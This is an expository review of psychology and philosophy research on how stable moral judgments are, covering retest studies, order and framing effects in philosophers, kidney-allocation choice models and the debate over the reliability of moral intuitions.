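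The ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.66, just below the conventional threshold of 0.70. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases they reversed their verdict, crossing from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so many were more than small shifts around the midpoint. In another 11% of cases, participants changed their rating to or from "neither".

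| Dilemma | Correlation | Ratings changed | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon kills a patient to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Push | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| A mother smothers her crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| A man's shouts draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| A hostage kills another hostage so that a guard will free the rest | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
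| A visitor diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |

The surgeon case had the fewest changes but one of the lower correlations. The correlation is probably lower because most people reject the surgeon's act, which leaves little variation between participants. The gas and shark cases were among the least stable. Both are built like Switch, which is also sensitive to order.

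About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, so the reversals did not come from a small group of erratic people. The figure would have been about 59% if everyone had been equally likely to reverse and each reversal had been independent of the others. Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian or not, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

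### Why the answers changed

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis from the same project, found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. Rehren had predicted that judgments about the dilemmas, which are hard by design, would be less stable. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different scales and intervals between sessions.

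Moral attitudes can be fairly durable in other settings. In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes were more stable the more they saw them as moral. This was true even among attitudes of similar certainty and perceived importance, although the effect varied in strength by topic. People may have held their attitudes to familiar topics for years, but few have a settled opinion about a case involving sharks and swimmers.

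When participants changed a rating but stayed on the same side of the scale, the new rating was more extreme only 45% of the time. This suggests that they were not simply giving stronger answers because they felt surer the second time. Greater confidence also could not explain why participants switched sides.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong held a third session a week after the second to test whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, because they expected a reasoned change to last. 241 of the participants completed it properly. The odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for verdicts that had already reversed once as for those that had not. The researchers conclude that the changes generally did not persist.

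This conclusion is too strong. Only 12% of verdicts reversed between the second and third sessions, so odds five times as high mean that roughly a third of the reversed verdicts flipped back. If each person answered yes or no at random every week, with a fixed probability of saying yes, half of all reversals would flip back, whatever that probability was. The observed share is lower, so some changes of mind may have lasted. The estimate is rough, though, and some of the verdicts that did not flip back may have moved to "neither".

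The participants' own reports are better evidence that reasons don't explain most of the changes. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. This 16% accounted for about 19% of the reversals, only slightly more than their share. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse a verdict. Measures of enjoyment of thinking and of reflectiveness were weakly linked to reversals, one positively and the other negatively.

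### The judge's passing state

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether people's circumstances explain why their answers changed. A participant may have been tired, drunk or sitting next to a smelly bin in one session but not the other. Psychologists have studied the last of these most thoroughly, by exposing people to disgusting smells, tastes or images unrelated to the case they are judging. The disgust this causes is called incidental disgust, as opposed to disgust at the act itself.

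Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by a *d* of 0.11. At that size, a random disgusted person would judge more harshly than a random person in the comparison group about 53% of the time. They found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate to −0.01. They consider even the uncorrected figure an upper bound, because many of the experiments had confounds that could have produced the effect without disgust.

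The effect was strongest for tastes and smells, but the best-known experiment on taste failed to replicate. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported that a bitter drink made people judge wrongdoing more harshly, based on only 57 participants. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* describes the failed replication, in which several laboratories again gave people a bitter, neutral or sweet drink before they judged six stories.

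Even if the uncorrected estimate of 0.11 standard deviations were right, disgust could explain very little of the change from week to week. If people were disgusted in half of all sessions, which is surely too many, a shift of that size would account for about 0.3% of the variance in their ratings. A test-retest correlation of 0.66 leaves about 34% unexplained.

Even if disgust has almost no effect on average, it could make some people harsher and others more lenient, which would add noise without bias. These results also don't rule out effects of tiredness, alcohol or mood, on which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite conflicting studies.

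But people's answers vary even when their circumstances barely change. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had students answer the same moral questionnaire six times in one sitting of 20 to 25 minutes, and analysed 66 students' answers. The students moved a slider instead of picking a number, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer exactly.

A student's answers about harm and fairness tended to change together, and separately from their answers about loyalty, authority and purity. Clumsy use of the slider alone should not produce this pattern, and Surdina and Sanborn infer that the students' values fluctuated from moment to moment. The changes were not particularly large, and most questions were about general principles, so this is only indirect evidence about verdicts on particular cases.

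### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two sessions can show that an answer changed, but not which answer the person usually gives. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as how many years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the layout rearranged.

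Boerstler and colleagues measured stability separately for each person and each repeated case:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times the person judged the case

Someone who chooses patient A in eight out of ten sessions has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, since one of the two answers must make up at least half of the responses. Instability is lower than the chance that answers from two different days will differ. In this example, the answers differ in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of sessions, or 36%.

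The first experiment had 19 participants with enough answers to analyse, and the second had 52. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the instability for controversial cases at around 10 to 18%, with large differences between people, and it was 12 to 14% for the three controversial pairs in the second experiment. Given how widely people varied, two answers from the same person to one of these three pairs would differ roughly a fifth of the time, which is not far from the results for sacrificial dilemmas. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to all six repeated pairs.

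Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. Haste does not seem to be the cause either, because participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over these answers and 9.1 seconds over their usual choice.

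The best explanation in the data is that people waver over close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used a standard statistical model in which each feature of a patient adds to or subtracts from a priority score, and the gap between the scores determines how likely a person is to choose each patient:

ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = score of A − score of B

Suppose someone's choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, so A scores 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents, so B scores 1.8. The model predicts that this person will choose A only 55% of the time. If B had no dependents, B would score 1.0, and the model would predict a choice of A 73% of the time. So a person can keep the same priorities and still give different answers when the scores are close.

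People answered more consistently when their own weights put the two patients further apart, as the model implies, with a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs in the second experiment. How many features the patients differed on did not explain the results. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, but almost everyone chose the same patient every time because most of the differences favoured her.

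Some of these participants may have been indifferent between the patients. They had to pick one, and a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each day without being inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney. That is a good reason not to base an allocation policy on one day's answer, but it does not show that the person's judgment is unstable.

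### Unstable answers and unstable ways of deciding

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study, with eight features for each patient and up to five sessions. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

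Response stability was lower when the patients' scores were close, when a person seemed to weigh more features, and when the person took longer to answer. In the fitted model, stability is about 16 percentage points lower for someone who weighs four features equally than for someone who relies on one.

But the links between instability and both close scores and the number of features may be partly artificial. Keswani and colleagues inferred each person's weights from that person's choices. If someone answers haphazardly, the inferred weights will be small and spread over many features, so every pair will look like a close call and the person will appear to weigh every feature. The earlier study reduced this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that close calls were less stable.

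Keswani and colleagues also asked whether people changed how they decide. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models predict the same 10,000 new choices. They call the agreement between two sessions' models, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, model stability:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

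If two models agree on 80% of choices and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. A person who wavers over close calls but always weighs the features the same way could have unstable answers and a stable model. Someone else could answer the six repeated pairs the same way every time while their priorities change in ways that affect only other choices.

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, so "stable" in the table means only that a participant was more stable than about half of the group.

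| Answers | Model | People | What seems to have happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They weighed few features at first and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They weighed more features at first, but also came to rely more on the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weighed many features in much the same way each time |
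| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weighed the most features, and the weights kept changing |

The evidence that people in the last group kept changing their priorities is weaker than it looks. Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so someone who answers partly at random will appear to have new priorities in every session. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, even the models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed only 89% of the time between sessions, compared with 80% for real participants. Keswani and colleagues' measure of changing weights adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can only rise over time. They acknowledge that people in this group may have answered more randomly. The group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models.

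Boerstler and colleagues found that models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days. But they built each model in the first comparison from all of a person's sessions, and each model in the second from a single session. More data makes a model less noisy, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

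### What instability costs a model of someone's choices

For each participant, Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of the person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for those whose answers and models were both stable. They also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on all participants' choices. It made more errors overall, but the gap between these two groups was only 5 points.

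Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The same limit applies to reward models, which learn to predict people's approval of AI outputs.

Something about how people chose also changed across sessions, at least a little. If their answers had varied only at random, a model trained on one session would have predicted the next session and the last one equally well. But for the least stable group, errors increased the further a session was from the one used for training, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Across all participants, the models of two sessions also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

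### A considered change of mind or fatigue

Suppose a participant begins by weighing years of life gained, dependents, time on the waiting list and past crimes, but by the last session looks only at years of life gained. Her choices could be the same whether she had thought about the cases and decided that a criminal record should not count against a patient, or had got tired of reading eight lines about each patient and started looking for the line she cared about most.

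An AI system meant to reflect her values should follow her last session if she has worked out what she believes, but her first if she is now answering less carefully. Averaging the two sessions would produce priorities that she may never have held. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, while others try to filter out noise. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer has to know why people's answers changed before choosing between these methods.

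More choices of the same kind could show that her priorities had changed, and when, but not which explanation is right, because both can predict the same pattern. Ordinary tiredness is less likely, because the sessions were about two days apart on average and people had time to recover. But boredom with the task could have lasted, or people could have found a shortcut early and kept using it.

Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons. At the end of the study, they asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers named more features than their choices seemed to depend on. They may have cared about those features and stopped checking them, or they may have listed whatever sounded relevant. As with Julie and Mark, the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their judgments.

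An experiment could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Once a participant has stopped using a feature, researchers could present the next pairs of patients in a new format that makes every feature easy to read. Someone who had ignored the feature to save effort should start using it again, while someone who had decided it was irrelevant should keep ignoring it.

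## Whether expertise and second thoughts make judgments steadier

Most of the people in these experiments had no training in ethics, and many answered quickly. Philosophers who test moral theories against verdicts on cases may hope that their own are steadier. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* cites the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, who points out that ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinite series don't make anyone distrust mathematicians. Philosophers call this argument the expertise defence.

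### Order and wording effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Reading Push first makes people rate Switch more like Push, so they are more likely to give the two acts the same rating. The table shows how many rated them the same.

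| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

The philosophers' judgments were no steadier than anyone else's. The order of the cases also affected them in cases of moral luck and in pairs that compared an act with an omission, such as snatching a drowning man's life vest and failing to offer him one.

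In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would make the order effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, a version in which the agent pulls a lever to drop the man through a trapdoor. On their scale, where higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a *d* of 0.62, which is about the same as in Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiments with lay people. The sample was also large enough to reveal a small effect of Switch on Push, which averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came after Switch. The order effects were about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers, though the data don't rule out slightly smaller effects in philosophers.

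Half the participants had to reflect before answering. They were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and they saw the question only after a 15-second delay. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not make their answers depend less on the order of the cases.

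The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (77% of the philosophers), who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment (40%), or who claimed expertise on them (20%) than among philosophers outside each group. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This effect looks larger than in other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. The subgroups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit of expertise.

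The same participants also faced versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Nearly two thirds of the philosophers said they knew about such framing effects, and they were as susceptible as the rest.

Each participant then solved a similar problem with the opposite wording, and the share choosing the gamble moved closer to 50%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count this against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people" as "at least 200 people", because the wording should then have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second. The argument is not conclusive, because participants who noticed the resemblance and wanted to match their earlier choice would also have moved the share towards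 50%, however they read the number.

### Principles that follow the cases

To test whether philosophers with unstable verdicts might still be guided by a stable principle, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ended their 2012 questionnaire by asking whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had read Switch first, compared with 46% if they had read Push first.

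The gap widened when the order of the moral luck cases encouraged the same kind of response. 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference between the cases, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. For philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Non-philosophers' answers did not follow the order in this way, perhaps because few of them saw how the principle related to the trolley case. Schwitzgebel concludes that, at least in cases like these, philosophical skill is largely skill at finding principles to justify verdicts that come from the same influences as everyone else's. He acknowledges that the principles may still be true, since people can rationalise their way to the truth.

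The evidence for this conclusion is now weaker. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, so order had no clear effect. The questionnaire had changed, however, and now included disease problems between the trolley cases and the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took the version closest to the original, too few to show whether the old result would have reappeared. This matters for the dispute with Horne and Livengood because the effect on the doctrine was the best example of an order effect that learning could not explain.

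Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that replacing Push with Drop affected answers about a different principle. When asked about harming one person face to face to help several, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said this was morally *better* than harming someone less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. The two groups had read different cases, so some participants may have learned something from the shove in Push.

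### Whether these experiments test expertise

Rini argues that trolley cases are a poor way to compare philosophers with other people. Most philosophers have read, taught or written about these cases, so they can answer from memory. She has given the example of Peter Singer, who has written for decades about whether someone who would save a drowning child must also help the distant poor. If asked about it at a conference, he would not stop to work out his answer. An opinion formed years ago should not depend on the order of today's questions, even if the person holding it has no special expertise. So when an experiment finds an order effect in philosophers, Rini wants to know why they did not repeat their old answers.

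Some respondents may have lied about their degrees or read carelessly. Others may have had no opinion to repeat, and the questionnaire gave them no way to say so. In a survey of professional philosophers that allowed other responses, only 48% plainly accepted one of the two options in the trolley problem. None of these possibilities counts against the expertise defence.

Changing opinions are more worrying in philosophers, but Rini thinks they do no harm even there, as long as the philosophers know that their opinions change. John Rawls wanted moral theories to rest on considered judgments, which people make with confidence and keep over time. A philosopher who knows that she wavers about Switch will not build a theory on her judgment of it. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less influence on judgments people felt confident about.

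Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly to answer an early version of this criticism, so they asked about familiarity and stable opinions and made half the participants reflect. Schwitzgebel adds that in 2012 most of the philosophers took part within days of their department receiving the invitation, so probably few were impostors. Rini replies that "stable" may not mean to participants what it means in this debate, and that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable. She wants researchers to find philosophers who rely on a particular judgment in their work, ask how confident they are, let them answer "no settled view", and ask again later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's week-to-week experiment had roughly this design, but its participants came from the general public.

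In *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, Buckwalter objects that Rini offers no evidence for her empirical premises. He co-authored one of the experiments she criticises, but the objection is fair. Whether philosophers repeat old answers to familiar cases is an empirical question, and the order effects are evidence that many do not.

Rini also understates how many philosophers may have unstable judgments. She takes the drop from 70% to 28% to mean that only 42% were affected. But 42% is a minimum, like the figure in Demaree-Cotton's example, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

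The rating scale is unlikely to explain all of the shifts in the philosophers' answers. Someone can be sure that turning the trolley is permissible without having decided how good or bad it is on a scale from 1 to 7, so their rating may shift without a change of opinion. But a philosopher who thinks that only one of the two acts is permissible should not give both the same rating, and the share of ethics specialists who did so more than doubled when Push came first. The scale also cannot explain the results of the disease problem, where participants chose between two programs.

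### Other irrelevant factors

Whether expertise makes judgments steadier depends on which influence researchers test. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and lay people five moral cases, each adapted from a known bias in decision-making. One was a version of the shark story. Participants rated whether the man on the pier should make a noise, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed.

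When the five cases were combined, the manipulations affected both lay people and philosophers. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference was not significant. The disease problem produced the strongest effect and the only one that was significant in philosophers by the usual standard. The wording of the shark question affected lay people but had no detectable effect on philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage for the experts, although they accept that it would not remain significant after a correction for the number of effects they tested.

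By a more lenient standard, philosophers were also susceptible to two other biases. One was the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes how people choose between the existing options.

The remaining case concerned whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported this effect in both philosophers and lay people, though in opposite directions, and their study was one of the two that Rini criticised. Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect in either group and think it probably does not exist. Some of the early evidence that philosophers' judgments are unstable was therefore unreliable, but the order and disease results have held up better.

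Horvath and Wiegmann point out that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which irrelevant factors they resist. An expertise defence might succeed for one factor and fail for another, so each has to be tested experimentally.

Philosophers do not seem to lack general reasoning skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and a study in which intelligence analysts were *more* prone than students to the framing effect in the disease problem. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a similar pattern in research on language, where philosophers differed from lay people in their grasp of concepts, but this did not make them less prone to a related bias.

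A more likely explanation is lack of feedback, which critics of the expertise defence have emphasised. A chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game, but nobody can show a philosopher that her verdict on Switch was wrong. Thirty years of practice may therefore make her better at defending the verdict without making it more accurate.

### A second chance to answer

In most experiments on order and framing, people judge each case once and cannot revise their answers. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports experiments that let people reconsider. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged all the cases again. The second time, one group saw the cases separately, as before, while another saw both cases of each pair on one screen. A third group also saw each pair on one screen, but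 only after looking at their own first answers and saying whether these were consistent.

The researchers added up the gaps between each person's answers to the paired cases:

inconsistency score = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*₅ − *b*₅|

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the ratings of the two cases in the first pair, and so on. The score ranges from 0, for someone who rates every pair consistently, to 25.

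| How people reconsidered | Average score at first | Average score afterwards | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Cases shown together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Cases shown together after a prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

People's first answers to a pair were inconsistent 62% of the time. On reconsideration, they resolved 46% of these inconsistencies, reduced another 17%, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

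Showing the cases together helped significantly more than showing them separately (*d* = 0.27). The prompt added no statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.069). Its benefit also looks smaller in the groups' average scores, which fell by 42% without the prompt and 46% with it. People who admitted their answers were inconsistent tended to reduce the inconsistency more. But some of them left it in place, and some people removed inconsistencies they had not acknowledged.

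The 62% figure probably overstates how confused people are. Even a one-point gap counted as an inconsistency, and the average gap in an inconsistent pair was about 1.7 points. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed about half of their ratings when they judged the same dilemma a week later. Some gaps would therefore appear even if both cases in a pair were identical, and measuring how many would require a group that rated identical cases.

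Chance also explains part of the improvement. If people answer partly at random, pairs with a gap in the first round will tend to have smaller gaps in the second, even if nobody reconsiders anything. This should affect all three groups equally, so the comparison between them is the best evidence in the study. But seeing two nearly identical cases on one screen may lead participants to think the researcher expects identical answers, and some may have given them without changing their minds.

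Still, people were much more willing to revise their answers than those who condemned Julie and Mark. But accepting the counter-arguments about Julie and Mark meant giving up a firm conviction, whereas someone who has rated two equivalent cases 3 and 4 can become consistent by moving one rating a single step.

### Noticing other people's inconsistencies

Reconsidering only helps people who notice, at some level, that their answers conflict. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with samples representative of the UK population, one with 814 participants and the other with 1,623. People were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in somebody else's moral judgments than in their own. In the first experiment, this was also true of non-moral judgments.

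The second experiment tested three explanations. The first was that people are motivated to overlook their own inconsistencies. Having to account for their judgments to others should then make them more honest with themselves, but it made no difference, so any such motive would have to be unconscious. The second was that people spend less time reviewing their own answers than others' answers. They did, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The third was that people see inconsistency in others because they don't know the others' reasons. Luptakova and colleagues used low confidence as a sign of this and found no support for it, but confidence is an imperfect measure because people can misunderstand someone's reasons and still feel sure they understand them.

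LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views. This advice is sensible but has limits. Academic philosophers regularly face hostile criticism of their views from colleagues, and order still affects their answers. But colleagues usually criticise a published argument and rarely get to compare what its author would have said about Switch on two different days.

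### Consistency without correctness

People can remove an inconsistency by changing the better of their two answers. Suppose two equivalent cases both deserve a rating of 2, and someone rates them 2 and 4. Her mean squared error is 2, and her inconsistency score, the difference between the ratings, is also 2. Making the ratings equal always lowers the inconsistency score to 0, but the effect on the error depends on the rating she chooses. The error falls to 0 if she rates both cases 2, falls to 1 if she rates both 3, and rises to 4 if she rates both 4.

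Replacing two conflicting ratings with their average never increases the mean squared error, whatever the correct rating is, but using one of them for both cases can as much as double it. Greater consistency therefore doesn't establish whether people's judgments have improved, though both answers can be right only if they don't contradict each other.

Order effects can produce consistency. Philosophers who read Push first were more likely to treat Push and Switch alike, and in the 2012 study they were also more likely to reject the principle that distinguishes the two cases. If Thomson is right that the two acts differ morally, the order of the cases led some of these philosophers to a consistent but mistaken view.

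A reader of Schwitzgebel's post asked what would happen if philosophers learned about the order effect and could then revise their answers. Schwitzgebel did not know, but he thought that learning about the effect would probably weaken it, though it might instead strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might do so in a way that "doesn't track the moral truth".

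### Judging cases alone or side by side

The reconsideration experiment suggests that people should, when they can, judge cases side by side (joint evaluation) rather than each on its own (separate evaluation). But the choice between the two methods can reverse which of two acts looks worse.

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people in total. The studies compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when the acts were evaluated separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they were evaluated together. This reversal occurred both when different people made the separate and joint evaluations and when the same people made both.

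The form of the question can cause a similar reversal. In a matching task, people supply the number that would make two options equally good, such as how many lives a direct killing would have to save to be no worse than an indirect one. Landy and colleagues found that the direct killing that saved many lives came out as better more often when people did a matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. Susceptibility to these reversals correlated with how much people say they trust their intuitions. Landy and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task, instead of recalling an opinion they already hold.

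People can rank two acts one way in separate ratings and the opposite way in joint ratings without contradicting themselves. A person who calls one animal a large mouse and another a small elephant does not think that the mouse is bigger. Someone rating an indirect killing on its own may likewise be comparing it with other indirect killings, without meaning that it was better than the direct one. This is a reason to prefer joint ratings for deciding which of two acts is worse, because people compare the acts with each other only when they rate them together.

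Joint evaluation also makes numbers easier to use. People find it hard to say how much better an act is for saving forty people until they see another that saves five. However, a number that is easy to compare may get more attention than it deserves. The two acts that Landy and colleagues' participants judged differ in both how the agent kills and how many people survive, and philosophers disagree about how much each matters. Someone who thinks that only the number of survivors counts will say that joint evaluation corrected a mistake, while someone who thinks killing directly is especially wrong can say that the comparison distracted people from what the agent does to the victim.

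The argument for joint evaluation is much stronger when the two cases differ only in something that hardly anyone would defend as relevant, because people who see both can check that nothing important has changed. Kneer and Machery's participants could see that both mothers had taken the same risk, and most blamed them equally.

When the cases differ in ways that may matter, the result also depends on which case the researcher chooses for comparison. Even when people judged the cases one after the other, Wiegmann and Waldmann found that Switch looked worse after Push and, if anything, slightly better after PosPush. A single comparison therefore can't establish the right verdict on Switch. A more careful method would compare Switch with several cases, in varying orders, and give more weight to a verdict that people reach in every comparison.

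## Whether these effects make moral judgment unreliable

Philosophers have to trust a verdict at some point, however carefully they compare cases. Moral intuitionists think this can be reasonable because some moral judgments are justified by themselves, so a person doesn't need to be able to infer them from other beliefs. Intuitionists disagree about where the justification comes from. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks it is enough that a reliable process produced the judgment, while Robert Audi also requires a certain kind of reflection.

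Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against all such views in 2008. He defines a moral intuition as a strong, immediate moral belief, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People give contrary verdicts on cases that differ only in wording, order or something else that is morally irrelevant.
2. Contrary verdicts on equivalent cases cannot both be right, so the process that produces them is sometimes wrong.
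3. If a process is wrong often enough, and people ought to know this, they are not justified in trusting its verdicts without independent confirmation.
4. The process that produces moral intuitions is wrong often enough, and people ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions are not justified by themselves.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, say that inference can still justify moral judgments, so doubt about moral intuitions is not general scepticism about morality. But an inference to a moral conclusion normally needs a moral premise, and if that premise rests on an intuition, the same doubt applies to it.

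### How many verdicts depend on the frame

Demaree-Cotton accepts the third step for the sake of argument but thinks the evidence for the fourth is too weak. A change of wording that *could* reverse a verdict does not matter much if it rarely does so. She therefore asks how often a frame determines a verdict, meaning that the person would have given an incompatible verdict if the frame alone had been different.

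One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Nick is selling Kathy a car that may soon break down because of a manufacturing defect, and he lies to her about it. Participants rated the lie with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who started with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the verdict of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

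She did the same subtraction for thirty statistically significant effects on moral judgments, most of them order effects. The share of people whose verdict would have stayed the same averaged about 80%, ranging from 60% to 96%. Three of the four results below 70% came from Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, which had only 25 people per order. The fourth compared what "you" and "Jim" should do, and she doubts that this difference is morally irrelevant. She thinks 80% is probably good enough for a judgment to be justified until there is a reason to doubt it.

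McDonald and colleagues reply that her survey left out many published studies, and that the difference between two groups' responses is not the probability that a random person's verdict depends on the frame. The disease problem shows how much the two can differ. In the original experiment, 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the sure option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. The table shows two mixtures of people that would each produce these percentages.

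| How a person would answer the two versions | Fewest people switching | Most people switching |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option in both | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option for "saved", gamble for "die" | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for "saved", sure option for "die" | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble in both | 28% | 6% |
| **Total who switch** | **50%** | **94%** |

In either mixture, the people who switch in the usual direction outnumber those who switch the other way by 50 percentage points (72 − 22), so at least 50% must switch. Each person who switches the other way must be matched by one more who switches in the usual direction, which adds two people to the total. Those who switch the other way take the sure option in the "die" version, which only 22% of people did, so at most 50 + 2 × 22 = 94% switch. In general, if *p*% and *q*% of people take the sure option in the two versions, the percentage who switch lies between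 |*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 200 − *p* − *q*.

Recruiting more participants would make the 72% and 22% figures more precise but would not show which mixture is correct. Researchers can find that out only by giving both versions to the same people. Until they do, a mild assumption narrows the range. Some people probably dislike gambling with lives whatever the wording, so those who take the sure option in one version should be at least as likely as anyone else to take it in the other. If so, at most 62% would switch, the figure expected if the two answers were unrelated (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22). Within-subjects data could also test this assumption.

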